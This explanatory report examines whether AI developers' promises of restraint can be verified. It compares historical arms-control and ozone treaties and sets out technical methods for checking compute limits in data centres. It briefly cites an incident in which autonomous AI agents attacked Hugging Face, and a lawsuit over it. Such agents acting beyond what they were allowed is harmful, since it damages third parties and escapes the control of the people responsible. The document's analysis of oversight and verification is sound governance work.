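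It is unclear from the public accounts who is right. A company can have legitimate secrets, and a well-meaning employee can mishandle them. But the dispute arose ten days after OpenAI signed an accord that calls for independent evaluation, and the three researchers feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an evaluator will learn less if other employees now hesitate to answer questions. Companies that want outsiders to trust their evaluators would do well to agree in advance on what staff may tell the evaluators and who settles disputes.

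### Promises between the United States and China

Amodei's third step had begun modestly before the accord. At their summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up the channel for AI-related incidents, which Amodei welcomed as a hotline. It can help a government explain an accident before its rival mistakes it for an attack. It does little to reassure either side that the other has slowed down, since neither has promised to.

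The summit also did not commit Trump to anything broader. By October 2 he was dismissing appeals for cooperation with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The two governments had planned an AI dialogue for November. The agreement reported from that month was the one on AI and military strikes, which places no limit on training more capable models. Neither government therefore had much more reason than before to believe the other would hold back.

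European diplomacy had a similar emphasis. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on November 10, opens with a shared interest in AI that is safe and widely available, and aims to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". It acknowledges that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. A government can sincerely believe this and still want its own companies to advance as fast as possible.

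### Did anyone slow down?

OpenAI came closest to visible restraint when it paused training and shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman also said the company would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Pausing is more convincing than signing a document, because rivals can use the time to get ahead. But companies also drop models that disappoint them or that a better one is about to replace. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and it is unclear whether the pause had delayed this model or whether OpenAI had kept working on it in place of GPT-6.1 Astra.

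AI companies kept releasing new models after the pause. Meta introduced its Muse Wonder models on October 12. Google gave selected users Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28 and released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, its fourth model in seven weeks. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had found that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, a rate at which a five-point gain would take a little over four months. It judged the new record to be above that trend, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2's score within days.

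This is evidence against any sharp slowdown in the models that companies released, but much weaker evidence about whether their promises had an effect. Companies had probably done much of the work on the November models before Amodei's essay appeared, so any change in their plans may show up only in 2027. Amodei was also alarmed that AI had begun to speed up AI research, so the old trend is a poor guide to how fast companies would have gone without the promises.

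Suppose that the record would have risen by 30 points a year without any restraint, and that the companies' caution reduced this to 20. They would have slowed down by a third, but outsiders would see an acceleration from the old rate of 14. A company that had changed nothing could also claim that it would otherwise have gone faster. Amodei wrote in September that "progress will still seem fast". He may be right, but if restrained progress still looks fast, it is almost impossible for outsiders to catch a company breaking a promise to pace itself. The promise is also less useful to honest companies, because a rival that cannot see any restraint has no reason to match it.

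Promises would be easier to test if they specified a rate. Companies could agree, for example, on a minimum time between large increases in capability, or on how much of their research AI systems may do without human involvement. The embedded evaluators could then check whether companies kept to those limits. In November Amodei moved in this direction with an outline for legislation based on five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors without people), and pacing. He reported that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalize them over time. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but wrote that Anthropic would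 stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The same essay also has the best argument that companies can influence each other without a law, a process Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He believes customers and the press can have a similar effect. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and copying a safety practice is an inexpensive way for competitors to attract them. But a company that slows down could lose its place among the leaders, and Amodei wants legislation as well as a good example to get companies to do it.

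His position gives some support to the moderate version of the claim, since a persuaded developer concluded that persuasion had to be backed by law. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had nothing to gain, but a company near the front of the race might also benefit from a law that held its rivals back. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning makes it hard to argue that Anthropic's leaders were unaware of the danger, and the valuation shows how much money they would forgo by stopping.

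The companies also faced some threat of penalties. Duball describes a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, in which the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of unpredictable legal claims, and the European Union had binding powers over AI models. Some of the new caution may therefore have come from fear of courts and regulators, which would make it weaker evidence of what persuasion alone can do.

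Still, the incidents and the arguments that followed led to action as well as statements. Within three months, Anthropic had let evaluators in, OpenAI had shelved a model, and six companies had agreed to hire auditors. These were the less demanding or more easily reversed forms of restraint. None of the companies publicly accepted a fixed limit on its speed. Their leaders may not have been convinced enough to risk losing the race, or they may have been willing to slow down together but unable to do so without the government support that Amodei had asked for and Trump did not give.

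## Arms and environmental agreements with and without inspection

Governments have often tried to restrain dangerous technologies, either through promises alone or through agreements backed by inspections and penalties. Promises alone have held where cheating brought little advantage or was visible to everyone. They failed worst where a government could gain by cheating in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. But inspectors also missed hidden programmes, and some well-inspected agreements ended because a party no longer wanted them.

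| Agreement | Promise | Detection | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kellogg-Briand Pact, 1928 | Renounce war | None needed, since invasions are visible | None | Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Stop test explosions | Each side's own instruments | Others resume testing | The Soviet Union resumed after almost three years |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Give up biological weapons | No inspectors | Complaint to the UN Security Council | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
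| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Destroy chemical weapons and make no more | Declarations and inspections | Loss of treaty rights, referral to the UN | Members destroyed all declared stocks, but Syria cheated |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Give up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | On-site inspections until 2001, satellites | Withdrawal by the other side | The parties destroyed 2,692 missiles; the treaty ended in 2019 |
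| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Most members forgo nuclear weapons | Inspectors check nuclear material | Referral to the UN, sanctions | Most complied; Iraq cheated and North Korea left |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | National reports, air measurements | Trade restrictions, loss of aid | Production nearly ended |

### Promises that nobody enforced

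The Kellogg-Briand Pact began as a way for the United States to avoid a stronger commitment. The French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, had proposed a peace pact that might have obliged the United States to defend France. The US secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, responded by inviting every country to renounce war. According to the National Museum of American Diplomacy's *The Kellogg-Briand Pact*, Kellogg and President Calvin Coolidge knew that not all countries would agree and comply. The pact did not define its terms or make anyone responsible for punishing an aggressor. When Japan invaded the Chinese region of Manchuria three years later, inspectors would have added nothing, because the invasion was already public and no other signatory was willing to fight over it.

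The pact may still have slowly changed what countries regard as legitimate. In *Outlawing war, it actually worked*, the law professors Hathaway and Shapiro argue that the outlawing of war helps to explain why countries now trade for things they once took by conquest. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXI 15* gives their main evidence, which is that conquests averaged one every ten months between 1816 and 1928 but barely one every four years after 1945. War on the Rocks' *The False Dawn of International Law* objects that the drop came in 1948. By the professors' own count, there were 1.21 conquests a year before the pact and 1.15 a year in the two decades after it. By 1948 the world also had nuclear weapons and the United Nations, so it is hard to credit the pact with much of the change. Even if the pact deserves the credit, the new norm took hold only after twenty years and a world war.

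The moratorium on nuclear tests is better evidence for persuasion, because public fear of radioactive fallout helped bring it about. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, which put pressure on the United States to follow. Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that the experts concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The next day President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries stopped that autumn, although nobody had built the posts.

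The halt lasted almost three years, during which the weapons laboratories stayed ready to resume testing. The Pentagon kept pressing for new tests, and American officials worried that the Soviets were testing in secret. France, which had made no commitment to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing "without warning but after a great deal of preparation", according to a White House statement published by The American Presidency Project. The United States responded with underground tests within weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until the following spring. A pause that leaves staff and equipment in place can end as soon as one government chooses, and the side that has prepared in secret gets a head start.

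The powers could not turn the moratorium into a full treaty because they disagreed over inspections. The United States at first wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory, and President Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept two or three at most. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His concern is an example of the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

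In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from outside their territory. They kept this promise without inspectors. But the treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to detect and mattered most for developing new weapons. Underground testing became routine as a result, and the arms race continued.

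### The Biological Weapons Convention

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced the end of the US offensive biological weapons programme, though no treaty required it and no foreign inspectors would check it. Over the next few years, the United States destroyed its stocks and converted the facilities. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that Soviet intelligence never located a hidden American programme after that. A great power can therefore give up a whole class of weapons by its own decision. However, the United States gave up fairly little, since it had nuclear weapons and its officials doubted that biological ones were of much military use.

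Britain proposed that the Biological Weapons Convention include on-site verification and a ban on research, but the Americans and Soviets removed both provisions. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, many of them run by Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. Some plants could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to.

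Persuasion contributed to this decision too. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Soviet biology had fallen behind, and that scientists appealed to the military uses of genetic engineering to bring it into the country. Scientists who want resources for a dangerous technology can be as persuasive as those who warn against it.

The Soviets also had no good way to check that the Americans had stopped. Until 1971, American agencies used a double agent to tell them falsely that a secret US programme continued. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the deception did not affect their decision. But it shows how easily a sincere renunciation can fail to reassure the other side when they cannot verify it.

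In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned much more about the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989, when the director of a weapons laboratory defected. American and British leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet government to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed.

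Boris Yeltsin admitted the existence of the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992. Zilinskas writes that Yeltsin ordered it to stop, while Leitenberg emphasizes that Yeltsin left the same military officials in their posts. Foreigners gained access to the Biopreparat facilities because the United States and the European Union paid to convert them to civilian work, but three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Exposure had little effect until the Soviet state collapsed, and even then paying for conversion secured more access than protest did.

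Inspectors might have had trouble recognizing the programme, since the equipment that grows bacteria for weapons can also make vaccines. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors there had far stronger powers than any treaty has provided. They noticed that Iraq had imported much more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could need, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme. Determined inspectors can therefore expose such a programme, but in Iraq it took them four years, even with those powers.

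### What inspectors missed

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their weapons and relevant civilian plants, including privately owned ones, and to admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of an undeclared site in another country, but governments have been unwilling to use this right. By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents.

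Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under pressure from Russia and the United States, and to avoid air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but did not declare everything. Its forces then attacked civilians with chlorine, a common industrial chemical, and in 2017 with the nerve agent sarin. International investigators blamed the government for the sarin attack, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The United States bombed a Syrian air base in 2017 and struck again with Britain and France in 2018. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but neither this nor the earlier measures produced a full declaration.

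The missing weapons began to turn up only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) reports that the new authorities and OPCW staff uncovered a cache that Assad had never declared. By September 2026, Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). The OPCW had long suspected gaps in Syria's declaration, but it needed a cooperative government to find what was missing.

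Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to build a nuclear bomb, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The agency discovered the scale of the effort only after the Gulf War. In 1997 it introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that agree to it.

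The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been more successful than many people expected. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today nine do. Inspections helped, but American security guarantees also gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb.

### Verified agreements that collapsed

North Korea shows that detection can achieve little when the penalties are too weak. In 1992 inspectors took samples at its nuclear site and found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The Non-Proliferation Treaty provides for special inspections as well as routine ones, as the political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes, and in 1993 the IAEA asked for one at two suspected waste sites. North Korea responded by threatening to leave the treaty. A deal with the United States then froze its plutonium production for eight years,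 with inspectors watching the site. The deal broke down after the Americans accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It has kept its weapons despite years of sanctions.

The INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had some of the most thorough inspections of any arms agreement. Inspectors counted missiles at bases, watched their destruction and lived beside a missile factory in each country to check what left it. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. According to American intelligence, Russia had tested it at long range from a fixed launcher and at short range from a mobile one. The treaty permitted each kind of test in some circumstances, but together the tests helped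 Russia develop a forbidden weapon. Russia insisted that the missile's range was within the limit.

American sanctions on two of the companies involved did not change Russian policy, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. It also wanted to match the missiles of China, which had never joined. A holdout that grows stronger can therefore make an agreement's members less interested in staying, even when they can detect cheating.

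An agreement can also collapse even when inspectors find that everyone is complying. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for sanctions relief, and the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 because he considered its terms too weak. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

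### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that did not join, which made staying out expensive. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to help poorer countries pay for alternatives. China and India then joined, and eventually so did every other member of the United Nations. The trade restrictions and the fund were probably much more effective at bringing in holdouts than an appeal to protect the ozone layer would have been by itself.

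Scientists can also detect violations without entering the country responsible, because CFCs escape into the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and investigators from an environmental group found foam makers there who admitted using the gas. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level. The government appears to have been slow to police its companies rather than determined to break the treaty, so exposure was enough to make it act.

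### Taboos that hold without inspectors

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even against enemies that had none. No inspector enforces this restraint, though fear of retaliation contributes to it. In the Second World War, the main European armies did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield, although they had large stocks and the treaty against it did not provide for inspections. Before and during that war, Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, where their opponents could not retaliate with gas. Moral disapproval was apparently much more effective when combined with the threat of retaliation.

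These are taboos on *using* weapons, which is hard to hide. A taboo on *having* them may only lead states to develop them in secret. In 1938 the Soviet marshal Kliment Voroshilov said publicly that the country was "fully prepared" to use gas and bacteriological weapons if its enemies did. According to Zilinskas, Soviet leaders considered this a gross indiscretion, because they wanted the world to think that only capitalist states had such weapons. They cared enough about the norm to hide their programme, but they did not end it. A taboo on building AGI would have the same weakness if developers could build it in secret.

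### Do treaties need management or enforcement?

Scholars disagree about why states keep their agreements. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states tend to comply whether or not anyone punishes them. Governments negotiate treaties that suit their interests, officials find it easier to follow a rule than to reconsider it constantly, and leaders feel some obligation to obey the law. In their view, violations often result from unclear wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the time that social and economic changes take. They therefore favor discussion, help and openness over sanctions, which are costly and hard to organize. They admit that nobody can measure how often states comply overall, so they assume a tendency to comply rather than demonstrate it.

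Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that compliance is high because most treaties require little. They compare governments to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals by 75% and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. They measure cooperation by a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979, for example, would have let the superpowers' nuclear arsenals grow by 50–70%.

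In one model of a trade agreement, deeper treaties need stronger penalties. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each can punish the other's cheating by abandoning the agreement for a while. A punishment lasting only two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut in tariffs. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

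The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars, supports the case for verification and enforcement. Japan broke it systematically, and its cruiser *Atago* was 20% heavier than announced. Two American aircraft carriers also exceeded the limit. Unclear treaty wording cannot explain why ships were secretly too heavy. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about.

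Rules against oil pollution at sea offer a more encouraging example. From 1954 to 1978, the rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal amount. The rules then required special ballast tanks, which inspectors could check in port. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. Supporters of the management approach present this as a success for openness. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

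Neither school can easily prove its case, because governments choose which treaties to sign. The political scientist Beth Simmons notes that this makes it hard to separate a treaty's effect from the purpose for which states created it. Downs and colleagues doubted that the Montreal Protocol had much depth, since most of the early cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification. Their criticism fits the original target of halving CFC use better than the near-total phase-out that followed. The INF Treaty was deep, but they wondered how much of its depth came from the treaty and how much from the transformation of the Soviet Union.

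Management and enforcement often work together. In the 1990s Russia told the other parties to the Montreal Protocol that it could not stop making CFCs on time. They restricted its exports, and foreign donors paid to close its factories. Chayes and Chayes, who favour management, also describe a case in which a lack of response may have encouraged a violation. The 1972 treaty on missile defences required each country to put its early-warning radars on the edge of its territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States did not react. The Soviets then built another about 700 kilometres inside the border.

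Downs and colleagues concede that new ideas, technologies, prices and domestic politics have together produced more cooperation than all efforts at enforcement and dispute resolution combined. But they argue that policymakers know little about how to deliberately change other countries' ideas, and rather more about how to penalize those countries. For a government that expects to gain from AGI, a halt would be about as deep as a treaty can be, so the enforcement school's warning applies fully.

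### What carries over to AI

Satellites can find large data centres, which are at least as conspicuous as missile factories, but what happens inside is much harder to recognize. A missile programme has to test its missiles in the open and CFCs escape into the air, but a developer can train and test a dangerous model in the same building that serves ordinary customers. AI is closer to biology in this respect. An AI agreement might get round this problem as the tanker rules did, by regulating visible equipment rather than behaviour that inspectors can't observe.

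The OPCW inspects civilian chemical plants, which shows that dual-use technology can be inspected. But its inspectors can work from lists of chemicals and quantities, and nobody has an equally reliable list of what makes an AI model dangerous. The ozone treaty had a further advantage because chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs. An AI company that gives up AGI may have no equally valuable product to sell, although weaker AI could still earn it a great deal.

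A large AI training run may take only a few months, which would also leave inspectors and diplomats far less time than they had in the historical cases. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for most of two decades before a defector exposed the programme. Scientists took about five years to notice and report the new CFC-11 emissions. Diplomats had 14 years between the first evidence that North Korea was cheating and its first nuclear test, and still failed to prevent the test.

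Most treaties can also work despite some cheating. A few illegal foam factories delay the recovery of the ozone layer without preventing it, so Chayes and Chayes can reasonably aim for an "acceptable" level of compliance. If one unsafe AGI could kill everyone, the acceptable number of successful violations would be zero. The three countries behind the 1963 test ban met that standard, but they had banned only tests that the others could easily detect.

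Governments would have to control companies as well as themselves. Chayes and Chayes point out that any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but regulating private industry takes laws, money and expertise. Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI, so supervising them should be easier than finding every Chinese foam maker. But the companies have much of the expertise, and a government may want its own companies to beat their rivals. Biopreparat looked like a civilian organization while it worked for the Soviet military. A state that wanted to evade an AI agreement could use a private company in the same way, and inspectors would then need access to the company as well as the government.

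## How compliance with limits on AI development could be checked

If governments agreed to ban the use of more than 10^26 FLOP to train an AI model, inspectors could begin checking compliance almost at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and interviewing staff. Confirming what the chips had computed without exposing the developer's secrets would take equipment that researchers were still designing in 2026. The limit may also be too high, because some of that year's leading models needed less compute.

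Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the checking into two parts. First, a developer declares its large-scale computing, and inspectors confirm that the declaration is accurate and that the resulting models comply with the rules. Inspectors then check for undeclared computing, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Several governments already require developers to report on their own models, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification.

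### Inspecting a declared data centre

Inspectors would first count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this could be done immediately if the host country lets inspectors in. New chips could instead report their own location. Servers around the world would send each chip a message and time its reply to estimate how far away the chip is. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, so this works only if nobody can extract the key and use it elsewhere.

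Next, inspectors compare their count with the chipmakers' records. If a country bought 50,000 H100s and inspectors find 47,000, someone has to account for the other 3,000, which may be broken, resold or hidden. At the speed assumed earlier, 3,000 H100s would need more than two and a half years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only about three months to reach 10^25. How much the gap matters therefore depends on the limit, and also on which chips the agreement covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers only specialized AI chips and leaves open whether people could also use consumer graphics chips to break an agreement.

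Inspectors have to find out what AI chips are being used for. Data centre operators already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic for commercial reasons, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A large training run draws a lot of power for a long time, so a power meter can reveal a big cluster and give a rough estimate of its total operations. But climate simulations and financial modelling can draw power in much the same way. Software that combines several signals identifies training more accurately, though it becomes less accurate when a developer spreads the training across several providers.

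Inspectors could also make large training runs physically difficult. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a chip that answers customers' questions sends out only text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. This would require only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see the developer's code.

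Inspectors can test the operator's records by re-running a random sample of the recorded steps and comparing the results. This requires the operator to keep the starting point, data, code and result of each step. If 10% of the records are false, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record. If only 1% are false, the chance is 26%, and inspectors need a sample of about 300 to reach 95%. They also need a computer that both sides trust not to leak the developer's model or data, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes as hard to achieve.

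Honest records may still cover only part of the work, so inspectors also have to check that the recorded work accounts for the chips' available time. A site with 30,000 H100s can perform about 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If inspectors account for 90% of its chip time, the site could have performed at most about 10^25 FLOP in the rest, well below the limit. But ten such sites could together reach the limit in their unexplained time, so inspectors have to add up the unexplained time across a country or company as well as check each site.

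Finally, some sites may be undeclared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends prioritizing chip tracking over searches for secret buildings, because only a few companies make advanced chips and several small sites can act as one large one. Tracking is less useful for chips that disappeared before it began, so a government would have to rely on intelligence and informants to find them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to them and their families. He cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

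### The main designs and how ready they are

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit combined many of these ideas in an early proposal. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, developers would keep records showing how each snapshot was produced, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could collect a large number of unmonitored chips. The tracking could begin with sales records, but the snapshots require secure software on the chips and a way to catch developers who fake their training records. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed both as unsolved problems.

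According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, most of the approaches it reviews need years of research, but inspectors who can enter data centres could often do without them. One promising device is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, records what the chip does and can control which other chips it communicates with. A sealed enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. The report estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a related device that would record all network traffic entering and leaving a group of chips, but the device was still only a schematic design at the time.

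Baker and colleagues combine the methods into six layers, based on existing research and interviews with 18 experts. They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | AI chips keep protected records of their own work | Some features are common; full use needs research and perhaps new chips | States may not trust the chips' supplier |
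| Network taps | Separate devices copy the data passing between chips | Needs research, but some versions would fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters estimate total work, and inspectors re-run samples | Needs research, but would fit existing chips | Inspectors need trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
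| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Needs little preparation | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on suspected projects | In use for other weapons | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Only the three technical layers could measure compute precisely, and Baker and colleagues expect that violators could evade them until research makes substantial progress. They consider the human layers more than a stopgap, but nobody knows how well those would work against a state that selects its staff for loyalty and threatens their families. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed a great many people for most of two decades before one of its directors defected.

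*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford, estimates that even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, governments could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. A large training run may take only a few months, so governments that start this work after signing an agreement would have to rely on visits and informants for the first several generations of models.

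Rivals also have to accept the methods. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published a US-Chinese paper by Shih and colleagues, which describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. The earlier designs fit these categories fairly well, with audits and interviews under oversight, re-running samples under proof, and network taps and secure chips under infrastructure. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity and practical arrangements will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies. They also want the two countries to develop the tools in a way both can trust. That would help with the first weakness in the table, because neither country has much reason to trust a device that only the other has examined.

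In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary for Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data. This would ease the conflict between transparency and security that has prevented many arms agreements. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, written by a group that builds verification tools, proposes that the parties agree on a short list of claims that outsiders can check and keep everything else secret. Cryptography can show that nobody has altered a record, but not that the developer recorded everything, so inspectors would still have to count chips.

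### Missed violations and false alarms

Several layers of inspection can catch many more violations than one. If three independent layers each catch 50% of violations, the chance that all three miss a given violation is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so together they catch 87.5%.

Layers of verification catch fewer violations when they share a weakness. Secure chips, network taps and sensors all operate in declared data centres, so none can detect a hidden one. Suppose a fifth of violations happen at hidden sites and each of these three layers independently catches half of the rest. Together they then catch 70% of all violations. A fourth such layer would raise this to only 75%, while a whistleblower programme that independently caught half of all violations, hidden or not, would raise it to 85%. Governments would therefore gain more from adding a mediocre method with different weaknesses than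 from adding another good method with the same ones.

More layers also produce more false alarms. If each of three layers has a 5% chance per year of wrongly flagging an honest site, the chance that at least one of them flags it is 14%. In a country with 100 sites, one of which is cheating, inspectors could expect about 14 false alarms a year and at most one real one. If they acted only when at least two layers flagged the same site, false alarms would fall to less than one a year, but the chance of catching the cheating site would fall from 87.5% to 50%.

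It is better to treat a single alarm as a reason to look more closely, and to penalize only confirmed violations. For example, an unusual pattern of power use might lead inspectors to re-run more samples. The inspected country has to accept in advance that these follow-up visits are routine, or it may see each one as an accusation or an excuse for spying.

### Does a compute limit still measure the danger?

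These checks would verify that developers obey a limit on compute, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives reason to doubt that such a limit would restrain capabilities. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A treaty with the limit in the example would have allowed all of those models, however well inspectors enforced it.

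The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) calls this really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. The post notes that the figure includes the training that follows the initial stage, so it does not leave out a large amount of additional compute. One commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, and that a pause could not last as long. Another, Vladimir Nesov, was less worried because "most" models may not include the strongest. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 needed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods could reproduce it with a third as much, or about 10^26. If so, a somewhat lower limit would still have prevented a model of that quality.

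Since June, Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold for regulation, 10^25 FLOP of training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP had left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

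Lowering the limit makes inspection harder. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 2,900 H100s for 100 days. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so a run of this size is still within range. But if training methods continued to improve sixfold a year, a developer could achieve the same result a year later with about 480 chips, which is below that range. A compute limit could still restrain the largest projects in 2026, but enforcing it would soon require inspecting sites too small for these layers.

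### Measuring the model instead

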